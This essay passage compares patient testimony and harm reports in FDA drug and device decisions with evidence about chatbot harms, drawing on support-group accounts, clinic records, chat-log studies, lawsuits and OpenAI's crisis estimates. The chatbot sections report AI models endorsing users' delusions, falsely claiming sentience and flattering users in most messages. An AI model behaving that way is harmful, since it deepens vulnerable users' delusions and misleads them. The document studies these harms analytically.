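After the vote, Sarepta supplied muscle samples from another trial. In 12 boys, dystrophin had risen from an average of 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks. Everyone at the FDA accepted that the rise was real. Unger thought it was far too small to matter, comparing it to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from a pavement under ten inches of snow. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought even a small rise was reasonably likely to help, and she overruled Unger and his reviewers.

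He appealed. Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, told the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence, but added a personal view that the data did not justify approval. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug on 19 September 2016. Sarepta expected it to cost an average of $300,000 per patient, according to Brennan (2016) in *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval for First DMD Drug*. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* notes that the FDA had recently refused another Duchenne drug, which companies had tested in 290 patients in three randomized trials.

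In her memo, Woodcock justified the approval on the basis of dystrophin and didn't cite the boys' accounts as evidence that the drug worked. She did assume that families would value even a short delay in losing function.

The patients' influence is easier to see before the hearing. Borio found that Woodcock had brought the reviewers to between six and twelve meetings with patient groups, which one reviewer called "intense" and "intimidating". Woodcock said she had become involved partly because the 2013 article had aroused public interest, and that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014. The same reviewer said that she also asked for a longer public hearing than usual, and that the reviewers asked for a second day to present their own analysis in full but were refused. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval, and some of the messages to staff were abusive. He warned that approval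 would signal that pressure and intimidation guided the agency's decisions.

The effects of pressure and evidence are hard to separate here. Woodcock had long believed that the FDA was too cautious about drugs for rare diseases, and might have approved eteplirsen even without the emails. She also told the board reviewing the appeal that Sarepta needed the money from an approval to keep developing such drugs. Little of this appears in her memo.

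Ten years later, eteplirsen's benefit is still unclear. In November 2025 Sarepta announced the results of ESSENCE, a placebo-controlled trial of 225 people with Duchenne. It tested Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, two other Sarepta drugs that work similarly to eteplirsen but for different mutations. After 96 weeks, people on the drugs climbed a short staircase an average of 0.05 steps a second faster than people on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* reported a p-value of 0.309, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about 31% of the time if the drugs did nothing.

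Sarepta blamed doses that participants missed during the Covid-19 pandemic. When it left out the 57 people affected, the gap grew to 0.11 steps a second and the p-value fell to 0.09. But the company chose that analysis after seeing the results, and the p-value was still above the usual threshold of 0.05. ESSENCE is indirect evidence against eteplirsen.

Sarepta has nevertheless asked the FDA to convert the two sister drugs' accelerated approvals into full ones. The agency accepted the applications in June 2026 and aims to decide by 28 February 2027. In a letter reproduced in Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS 45* (2026), Sarepta thanked families who had joined studies, shared their experiences and campaigned, and said their commitment had helped to build the evidence now under review. Sarepta was grouping together three very different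 contributions. A boy who completes a trial adds to the evidence on whether the drug works, even if he never speaks about it, but a campaign of any size cannot.

### AMX0035 and the pledge to withdraw

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS, destroys the nerve cells that control movement and usually kills people within two to five years of their first symptoms. Amylyx combined an existing drug with a dietary supplement to make AMX0035, and tested it on 137 patients for 24 weeks. Patients on the drug lost function about a quarter more slowly than those on placebo. They did not live longer during the trial, but later, unplanned analyses suggested that they survived longer afterwards.

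The FDA first told Amylyx to run a second trial. Patients and advocacy groups responded with a torrent of complaints, according to Fagan. Amylyx later applied for approval with the one trial it had, while a larger one was under way.

At the committee's first meeting, on 30 March 2022, Teresa Buracchio of the FDA told members the agency had learned from people with ALS that they considered even small benefits meaningful and would tolerate a high level of risk. She said the agency's doubts about the trial remained even when it took this into account (transcript, FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting*, March 2022). The FDA was using the testimony to decide how much a benefit would matter, and the trial to decide whether there was one. The committee voted 6–4 that the data did not show that the drug worked.

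The campaign then intensified, and advocates said patients and supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FDA approves first ALS drug in 5 years after pleas from patients* (2022). In a rare step, the FDA reconvened the committee on 7 September to consider further analyses from Amylyx. The ALS community submitted more than 1,300 written comments in the weeks before the decision. The patient representative, Mark Weston, who had ALS, introduced himself by naming three friends from support groups who had died since April. Public testimony took up roughly a quarter of the transcript, as it had in March.

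Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, now described the original trial as successful but "not highly persuasive". He also argued that the law "demands" flexibility for such diseases, according to Pink Sheet's *Tolerating False Positives*. Committee members worried that the drug would stay on sale even if the larger trial failed, so Justin Klee, Amylyx's co-chief executive, promised to withdraw it in that case. The committee voted 7–2 in favour.

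All nine people who voted in September had also been at the March meeting, where only four of ten members voted yes, so at least three must have changed their minds. Courthouse News reported that the outpouring of comments had helped to sway them. It may have, but between the two votes members had also heard new analyses, a legal argument for flexibility and Klee's promise, any of which could have changed their minds.

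The FDA approved the drug as Relyvrio at the end of September, though the agency's reviewers acknowledged more remaining doubt than they would normally accept. In FDA Law Blog's *A Historic Day in Drug Development* (2022), a law firm that had worked for Amylyx praised the agency for the "special attention" it had paid to patients' voices.

On 8 March 2024, Amylyx announced that the larger trial had failed. Among 664 patients, those on the drug declined no more slowly than those on placebo (p = 0.667). McCaffrey reports in *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* that measures of quality of life and muscle function also showed no benefit. In April, Amylyx said it would take the drug off the market in the United States and Canada but let patients already taking it continue free of charge.

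The pledge worked, although it was weaker than it looked because the FDA had given Relyvrio an ordinary approval, not an accelerated one, so Amylyx had mainly its reputation at stake. Fagan noted doubts at the time about whether the company would keep its promise. The pledge was more meaningful because the larger trial had already begun and would report within two years. A promise to withdraw a product if a trial fails means very little when the trial hasn't started. An AI developer that kept a disputed model available on similar terms would need to publish the deciding measure and the date in advance.

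### Was early access a mistake?

Many ALS groups thought the evidence available in 2022 justified approval. *FDA Approves AMX0035 (RELYVRIO™) for Treatment of ALS*, which Heiden wrote for the Les Turner ALS Foundation, called the decision "fully justified by the data and the science" and said the drug could extend survival by 10 to 18 months. The larger trial did not support that claim.

The ALS Association, the largest US charity for the disease, had a defence that did not depend on whether the drug worked. It argued that people with ALS could not wait for the larger trial, because many of them would die before it ended. If a drug appears safe and there is some evidence that it works, they should be able to take it while researchers find out. The Association was not neutral, since it had helped fund the first trial with donations from the Ice Bucket Challenge, but its argument still deserves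 an answer.

Woodcock had told the eteplirsen committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving ineffective drugs but give little thought to the opposite error of rejecting effective ones. Patients bear most of the harm from that second error, and they have traditionally had little say in how regulators balance the two.

Suppose a patient values slower decline at 10 points and counts the drug's stomach trouble and daily bother as a loss of 1 point. If the drug has a one in five chance of working, taking it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point, so the patient should try it. If the chance is one in twenty, taking it is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 points, so the patient should not. Patients can supply the two values, but the argument also needs the chance that the drug works, which they can't supply.

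Critics reply that the calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. Relyvrio's list price was $158,000 a year, but the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which estimates fair prices for drugs, had valued it at $9,100 to $30,700. Unger had raised other objections over eteplirsen. Patients who believe in a drug may give up treatments that help them, such as steroids in Duchenne, and may refuse to stop taking it to join a trial of something better. Companies may learn that a small trial and a determined campaign are enough to win approval. An approval is also hard to reverse once patients depend on the drug.

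The critics are right about the costs, but the failed trial doesn't by itself prove that the FDA was wrong in 2022. A regulator willing to take reasonable chances will sometimes approve a drug that turns out to be useless. The stronger argument against the decision is that the evidence already looked weak to the FDA's own reviewers. In the decision's defence, the mistake ended after about 18 months because a good trial was running and the company acted on the result, which eteplirsen's supporters can't say of that drug.

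### Bevacizumab

Patients sometimes fail to persuade regulators. Bevacizumab, sold by Genentech as Avastin, starves tumours by blocking the growth of blood vessels. In February 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months but did not help women live significantly longer.

The confirmatory trials found that the drug delayed the cancer's progression by only about one to three months, and they again found no gain in survival. The drug also caused serious harm in some women, including dangerously high blood pressure, bleeding and perforations of the gut. In July 2010 an advisory committee voted 12–1 to remove the approval for breast cancer. Genentech contested the decision and obtained a two-day hearing in June 2011.

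Women with advanced breast cancer came to plead for bevacizumab. Some said it was keeping them alive and they had outlived their doctors' forecasts by years. They might have been right, and a woman whose tumours shrink after she starts a drug has some reason to credit it. But these women were also taking chemotherapy, and some advanced breast cancers progress slowly under any treatment. Nobody could tell which of the speakers would have done as well without bevacizumab.

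The committee voted unanimously against the drug. In November 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval for breast cancer because she had found no evidence that the drug helped women live longer or better enough to justify its risks. She also encouraged Genentech to look for a subgroup of women who might benefit.

Bevacizumab stayed on sale for other cancers after the decision, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, although insurers might refuse to pay.

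The women who defended bevacizumab spoke as movingly as the families who defended eteplirsen, and both groups were facing a fatal disease. The main difference was the other evidence. By June 2011 the confirmatory trials of bevacizumab were complete, while the committees that considered eteplirsen and AMX0035 each had one small trial and much room for judgement. Testimony seems to influence a committee most when the studies are weak, which is also when the committee is least able to notice that the testimony is wrong. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they are a good reason to start the studies before the campaign begins.

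### Alosetron

The fourth dispute went differently because trials had already shown that the drug worked, so patients were not asking regulators to believe that it did. Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, helped women who had irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhoea, although the average benefit over placebo was modest. The FDA approved it in February 2000. Within months doctors reported ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, and constipation severe enough to need surgery. Some patients died. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug in November 2000.

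Thousands of patients wrote to the FDA to say that their irritable bowel syndrome was more than the nuisance it sounds like to most people. Few would accept a risk of death to treat a nuisance, but some of these patients couldn't leave home, hold a job or eat a meal without planning for the nearest toilet. They had tried the alternatives and knew about the deaths, and they wanted the drug back.

The patients' testimony was good evidence for most of this, and their willingness to take the risk was better informed than most, because the warnings had been in the news. But their letters could not show how common the bowel injuries were, or whether women with severe symptoms were less likely to suffer them.

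In June 2002 the FDA allowed alosetron back on sale under tighter restrictions, the first time it had restored a drug withdrawn for safety reasons. Only women with severe, long-lasting symptoms who had not improved on other treatments could have the drug, and they began on half the previous daily dose. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it and could recognize the complications. Each patient had to sign an agreement stating that she understood the risks, and had to stop taking the drug if it hadn't controlled her symptoms after four weeks on the full dose.

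These terms followed closely from what the patients had said. Their letters had described severe illness and failed alternatives, so the FDA limited the drug to people in that position, who stood to benefit more from it at the same risk. The stopping rule kept women whom the drug didn't help from continuing to run that risk. A developer facing demands for the return of a companion-like model could ask whether a similar group of adults exists, but it would first need trial evidence that the model helps them. Alosetron's defenders had such evidence for the drug from the start.

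Under the restrictions, far fewer women took alosetron than before, partly because many doctors would not enrol in the prescribing programme. Some women who might have benefited never got the drug. The restrictions did not eliminate the danger, either, and doctors continued to report ischaemic colitis. The FDA had to keep relying on these reports because the injury was too rare for the original trials to measure well.

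## What can reports of harm show before studies exist?

The doctors who told the FDA about alosetron and ischaemic colitis were sending spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of someone being harmed while using a product. Patients and relatives can send them too. Senders don't have to prove that the product caused the harm, because regulators would rather investigate many coincidences than miss one drug that causes severe liver damage. Much of the evidence that chatbots have harmed people still consists of reports like these.

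### From a report to a study

When a report arrives, staff first check that it identifies a patient, a reporter, a product and an event. They also look for duplicates, since a patient, a doctor and a lawyer may all report the same reaction, and give the event a standard label so that "passed out" and "fainted" are counted together.

A reviewer then assesses the case. Suppose a woman faints two days after starting a new allergy pill. The reviewer asks whether the timing makes sense, whether the fainting ended when she stopped the pill, whether it came back when she restarted it, and whether anything else, such as another drug, could explain it. The Naranjo scale, a scoring sheet from 1981, turns the answers into points. A reaction that began after the patient took the drug earns two points, improvement on stopping earns one, and recurrence on restarting earns two. A plausible alternative cause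 subtracts one. After a few more questions, a total of nine or more means a "definite" reaction, and one to four means only a "possible" one. Doctors rarely restart a drug that nearly killed someone, so reports of the most serious reactions often can't show whether the reaction would recur, which is the most informative answer.

Reviewers also look for patterns across many reports. A common method is to check whether one drug's reports mention a reaction more often than other drugs' reports do. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports:

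| | Fainting | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New allergy pill | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |

Fainting makes up 5% of the reports about the pill (25 ÷ 500) and 1% of the reports about other drugs (995 ÷ 99,500). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio deserves a closer look if it is at least 2, is based on at least three reports, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Regulators call such a pattern a signal.

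The ratio doesn't mean the pill makes people five times as likely to faint. Everyone in the table reported something, and a pill that causes few other complaints will have a high share of fainting reports even if very few users faint. To measure the risk, researchers need a controlled study. They might reanalyse the original trials or compare the medical records of thousands of people on the pill with those of similar people on an older one.

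### Why a count of reports isn't a rate

Most people who have a bad reaction to a drug never report it, and reporting rates vary too much for any standard multiplier to convert reports into cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin peel away, over six years. The national reporting programme had received reports of about 4% of them, or one in every 25 cases. But at one Australian centre, about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, or one report for about every 1.4 cases.

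Even a complete count of cases would be hard to interpret without the number of people exposed. Forty cases among 10,000 users would be alarming, while forty among 10 million might be fewer than chance would produce.

The share of cases that people report also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists several reasons, including a drug's novelty, media attention and new legal requirements, and concludes that nobody can separate their effects on the total number of reports. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the growth in reports in the European Union's database seems to come mainly from members of the public describing non-serious reactions after a change in the law.

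Publicity can inflate a signal without anyone else being harmed. Suppose a newspaper links the allergy pill to fainting, and 50 users who fainted months ago send in reports. Fainting then accounts for 75 of the pill's 550 reports, or 13.6%, and the ratio rises from 5 to almost 14. The 50 reports may all be true, and they may bring the count closer to the real number of cases, but the ratio now depends partly on how many people saw the story. Lawsuits have a similar effect when lawyers advertise for clients. Reports from before the publicity are therefore especially valuable.

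### Antidepressants and suicidal behaviour

In 1990, psychiatrists in Boston described six patients who became intensely suicidal after starting the antidepressant fluoxetine, sold as Prozac. The next year, two other psychiatrists described three patients who had attempted suicide while on the drug. When all three took it again, they became so restless that they felt suicidal, as they had before. In September 1991, patients and bereaved relatives took such accounts to an FDA advisory committee, which found no credible evidence that the drug was responsible.

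The committee had reason for its doubts because depression can make people suicidal, and people often start an antidepressant when they are at their worst. Some would kill themselves soon afterwards even if the drug did nothing or protected most of the people who took it.

The question returned in 2003, when GlaxoSmithKline gave regulators data from its trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, in children. Suicidal behaviour was more common on the drug than on placebo, but the company had recorded much of it as "emotional lability". The FDA asked other manufacturers for their data. At an advisory committee hearing in February 2004, dozens of families described children who had killed themselves or tried to soon after starting an antidepressant. The FDA was already having the trial data reanalysed, but the committee urged it to warn doctors without waiting for the results.

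Specialists at Columbia University reviewed the descriptions of events in the trials without knowing who had taken an antidepressant, and judged which events were suicidal. The FDA then combined 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for antidepressants, the strongest kind it can require on a drug's label.

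The families were right that these drugs can make some young people suicidal, but no family could know whether a drug had killed their own child. About 4% of young people on the drugs had suicidal episodes, compared with 2% on placebo, so about half of the episodes on the drugs would have happened on placebo too. Later analyses partly supported the 1991 committee, finding no overall increase in suicidal episodes among adults over 24.

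### Essure

Essure, which the FDA approved in 2002, was a pair of small metal coils that blocked the fallopian tubes to prevent pregnancy. Women who blamed it for pain and heavy bleeding found each other through a Facebook group that started in 2011 and grew to tens of thousands of members. The FDA had received fewer than 1,000 reports about Essure by late 2013, but about 5,000 by mid-2015. Publicity alone could have produced that increase.

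But some of the complaints were easy to check. A scan could show that a coil had pierced a tube or moved into the abdomen, which couldn't be a coincidence. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Mao and colleagues used New York records to compare 8,048 women who had this type of procedure with 44,278 who had keyhole surgery to block their tubes. Within a year, 2.4% of the first group needed another operation, compared with 0.2% of the second.

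Women in the group also blamed Essure for illnesses elsewhere in the body. In 2018, Bouillon and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on a study of more than 105,000 French women. They again found more repeat operations after Essure, but no overall increase in problems such as allergies and autoimmune disease. The group's testimony had contained a strong signal about repeat operations and a much weaker one about these other illnesses. The FDA ordered a new study and a boxed warning in 2016, and Bayer, the manufacturer, stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018.

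The women had also put their case to an FDA panel in September 2015. White, Leiter and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory scripting*, studied that meeting and 18 others on the safety of implanted devices. About 30% of the patients who spoke asked for a recall, and no company representative did. Most patients (84%) relied on their own experience, while 2% cited clinical trials. These patients had chosen to attend, just as patients at approval hearings do, although the two groups wanted opposite outcomes.

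Panel members had about five more exchanges with each FDA speaker than with each patient, and researchers' opening remarks ran almost 700 words longer than patients'. This was a poor use of the witnesses, because even when a patient has spoken for only a few minutes, a panel can ask her for the details that a case assessment needs, such as when the pain began, what a scan showed and whether removing the coils helped.

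### Silicone breast implants

By the early 1990s, many women with silicone breast implants had developed connective-tissue diseases such as lupus and scleroderma, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Support groups gathered their accounts, and juries awarded some of the women millions of dollars. In 1992 the FDA restricted the implants mainly to women who needed reconstruction, because manufacturers had not shown that the implants were safe. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of the claims.

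About a million American women had breast implants at the time, and roughly 1% of women have a connective-tissue disease. Even if implants had no effect, about 10,000 women would have had both. Many would have become ill after the operation and noticed the sequence, and a support group could have brought together thousands of them.

A 1994 study by Gabriel and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 women of similar age who did not. Five women with implants and ten without them developed a connective-tissue disease, almost exactly the same rate. Larger studies also found little or no increase, and in 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that implants caused these diseases. The FDA allowed silicone implants back into general use in 2006.

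Women had been right about other harms. Implants ruptured, and hard, painful scar tissue formed around them. Doctors later found a rare lymphoma in the fluid and scar tissue next to some implants, and the FDA issued its first warning about it in 2011 on the basis of about 60 cases worldwide. Those 60 cases were stronger evidence than thousands of cases of lupus because this cancer hardly ever occurs in the breast without an implant. Judging by the better studies, the main alarm was mistaken, though some researchers still suspect a link with particular immune diseases.

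The women with lupus were as sincere as the women with displaced coils, and there were more of them, but the Essure and lymphoma signals were stronger because the injury was rare without the product and left physical evidence of its cause. Suicidal thoughts are common in depressed teenagers and leave no such evidence, so only comparison with placebo groups could show that the families were right. Delusions and suicides among chatbot users are more like the antidepressant cases than the displaced coils, because they also happen without chatbots, and people who are already in trouble may turn to a chatbot for help.

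### Complaints and accounts of delusions

Reports about chatbots are scattered among agencies, support groups, clinics and courts. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register, modelled on those for drugs, where users, relatives and health professionals could report harm. Without such a register, nobody can reliably compare two chatbots in a two-by-two table, because the existing collections use different categories and attract different people.

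The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes complaints from anyone. Gizmodo requested a year's complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some described mental health crises, but others were about cancelling a subscription, fake ChatGPT websites or bad advice on feeding a puppy. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported roughly 200 complaints about major AI companies in an FTC database. People who complain to the FTC know it exists and expect it to help, and someone with a billing dispute is more likely to do so than someone in the middle of a delusion. Neither the small number of complaints nor the vividness of a few therefore shows how great the danger is.

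The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, sent between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. More than half of all 185 accounts mentioned isolation, and about 17% mentioned a lost job.

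The form was for reporting harm, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots cause it. The clinicians could not check diagnoses or interview anyone. They often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion (Cohen's kappa was 0.52), and they agreed even less about whether it described a new mental illness (0.35). Morrin and colleagues call their work "preliminary signal detection", which is a fair description. One of them runs the Human Line Project, and two have received research funding from OpenAI for other work.

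Most of the 86 cases with a known start date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Either change could have contributed. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the form opened in August 2025, when recent events would have been freshest in people's minds. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts, but it is also the most popular chatbot and the first option on the form for relatives.

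Relatives and friends described a loss of insight, meaning that the person couldn't recognize their beliefs as a sign of illness, more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. They also mentioned isolation more often, by 54 points, but their form asked about it directly, which makes a "yes" more likely. A person in the middle of a delusion may praise the chatbot that is reinforcing it. Relatives may notice the change before the user does, or they may write only about the worst cases.

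### Clinic records and chat logs

Clinicians can ask about other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He had also taken a substance that could bring on mania, and Shah and Morrin attributed the episode to it. On the Naranjo scale, a similar case might earn two points for timing and one for improvement after the chats stopped, then lose one because the substance could also explain the episode. The total of two points would make the chatbot a "possible" cause.

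Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. According to clinicians' notes, chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off new symptoms in someone who had been well in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

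These patients didn't volunteer to be counted, so the study is a useful check on the support group's accounts. But the search found patients only if a clinician had written something about AI, and many clinicians may never have asked, so 28 is probably an undercount. Most of the patients (24) had interactions recorded after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. That isn't surprising, since more than half of the study period came after the launch, during years when chatbot use was growing quickly.

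Chat logs can show what a person and a chatbot wrote, and in what order. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them. Some users came through the Human Line Project and others through journalists, who had checked the real events described in the logs. An AI model sorted the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with those of human readers. The chatbots wrongly presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement) in more than 80%. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of cases.

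Moore and colleagues dropped logs that showed no delusions, so all 19 users in the study had them. They also had no logs from similar users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter those people in 80% of messages too, flattery alone can't explain why some users became deluded and others didn't. An AI company could make that comparison with its own logs. The researchers ask companies to share anonymized reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

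Logs also allow an experiment that would be unethical with a drug. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how other chatbots would reply when given the conversation histories of 18 affected users. Current models still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals. The test is a little like restarting a drug, except that no patient has to take it. It can establish that a dangerous kind of reply is still likely, but not what that reply would do to a person.

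### Lawsuits

Court filings contain more detailed accounts, but lawyers choose which cases to bring. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and another legal group filed the seven lawsuits of November 2025, which allege wrongful death and assisted suicide, among other things. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits concerned six adults and one teenager, and that the plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for delusions and suicides even in people with no earlier mental illness. Lawyers have good reason to prefer cases without an earlier illness, because the defence can't blame one. In Bergson and colleagues' hospital sample, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. Developers can't infer from the suits which kind of user is at greater risk.

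The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of incidents. In September 2026, lawyers filed 30 suits against OpenAI for victims of a single mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to a *Guardian* report quoted by the law firm Edelson (2026). The suits allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack. Each suit may properly represent a different person's losses, but a safety reviewer should count them all as one incident.

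A legal complaint sets out one side's allegations. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Court-ordered transcripts, medical records and internal messages can be better evidence than anything in a petition or a support group's files, but the case may settle before the public sees them.

State attorneys general have now sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026, followed by eight more states on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but one of the eight have Republican attorneys general. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They are seeking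 penalties, damages and changes to the product.

The eight states rely on consumer protection law, so a central question is whether OpenAI misled people about safety. A state could win by showing that the company hid a known risk, even if nobody knew how many users were harmed. It could also lose even if the harm was common, as long as OpenAI had disclosed it properly. The eight similar complaints filed on one day are not independent findings, because elected officials decide which accounts to feature and a lawsuit against a famous company brings attention.

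OpenAI's reply needs the same scrutiny. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that teenagers spend on average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average that low can still include very heavy use. If 99 teenagers use it for 10 minutes and one uses it for eight hours, the average is 14.7 minutes. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity, but the same teenagers may also confide in it.

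### How many users show signs of crisis?

Drug regulators often have to estimate how many people take a drug, but OpenAI knows how many accounts are active and can search their conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

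These tiny percentages represent large numbers of people. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, the first group contains about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million. The three can't be added together, because one person may be in all of them.

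OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that its detector produces false positives. When a problem is this rare, even a low false positive rate can account for a large share of the people flagged. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag 400 people correctly and about 300 by mistake. The total of 700 matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, but over 40% of the people flagged show no such signs, and the detector has missed 100 who do.

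A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. That share could range from 0.07% of users, if the same people show signs every week, to 3.6%, if different people do each week.

Above all, these figures count people in distress, whatever the cause. Some of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and a good reply may have helped some of them. Others may have got worse because of ChatGPT's replies. The figures don't show how many people ChatGPT helped or harmed.

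The figures are still useful as a partial denominator. Given them, 185 accounts or a few dozen lawsuits could easily be a small fraction of the serious cases. A company can also use them to work out how many conversations it would need to examine. OpenAI could get better evidence of cause by comparing the rate of new crises among similar users before and after a change such as the April 2025 update. Its October post doesn't include such a comparison.

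In the post, clinicians working with OpenAI judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm, and 42% fewer where users showed emotional reliance. This is evidence against GPT-4o, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined a good reply, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and nobody measured whether users fared better.

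The resemblance between Bergson and colleagues' rate, 0.013% of patients, and OpenAI's figures means little, although they wrote that the two converge. Their rate is the share of psychiatric patients at one centre whose notes described harm over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs of illness in a week, whether or not they were harmed.

### Should reports of harm count for more?

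Someone who credits GPT-4o with saving their life could fairly ask why a company should take a bereaved family's account more seriously than their own, since both accounts are weak evidence in the same ways.

Severity, the usual reason for giving reports of harm more weight than reports of benefit, only partly justifies doing so. A suicide matters more than a pleasant evening of conversation, but many accounts of benefit are also about suicide. If one user writes that a model talked them out of killing themselves, and a family writes that it talked their son into it, the stakes are equal. A company that gives extra weight to grave outcomes has to do so for reports of benefit as well as reports of harm.

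A better reason for caution is that a company can switch a feature off for two months, study it and switch it back on, but it can't restore a life. Suppose the reports suggest a 10% chance that a feature causes 20 severe delusions a month per million users. Leaving it on would then cause an expected two cases a month per million users. If users would lose only some convenience, it is sensible to switch the feature off during the study. But if there is also a 10% chance that the feature prevents equally severe crises at the same rate, the expected harm and benefit cancel out, and the reports of harm no longer justify switching it off.

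People who have died also can't testify, and other people reported all four suicides in the Human Line Project's accounts. Suppose a model prevents ten suicides and contributes to ten others. All ten survivors can thank it in public, but the families of the dead may find the chat logs in only four cases. Readers would then see ten accounts of benefit and four of harm. People who are hospitalized or delusional may also be silent, or may still be praising the model.

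This bias is real, but its size is unknown, and other biases work in the opposite direction. Journalists and lawyers search for deaths and rarely for recoveries. A lonely man who would have reached a crisis without the model will never know to report that benefit. A company can reduce the underreporting of harm by inviting reports from relatives, clinicians and coroners, but it can't justify a fixed ratio, such as counting one report of harm as equal to three of benefit.

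Companies should therefore give reports of harm priority when deciding what to investigate and whether to take a temporary precaution, but shouldn't lower their standard of proof when deciding what the model caused. Confusing these decisions can itself do harm. In the implant cases, many women spent years afraid of a disease that their implants probably hadn't given them, and some had the implants surgically removed.

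Even a correct warning can cause harm. After the FDA warned about antidepressants, doctors prescribed them to fewer young people, and researchers still dispute whether this led to more suicides among those left untreated. A developer that makes a model colder for everyone after a few terrible cases runs a similar risk, and counts of harm are unlikely to include the people who lose a source of support.

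## What does a survey run by a model's own users show?

GPT-4o's users have tried to count those people themselves. The *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) reported answers from 645 people in December 2025 and added a smaller follow-up in February 2026. Duchesne was a doctoral candidate in plant science, and Xu, who designed the survey, had a master's degree. They disclosed that both were active in the #keep4o community and relied on GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, a tool that helps a person manage a disability or illness. They wrote the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

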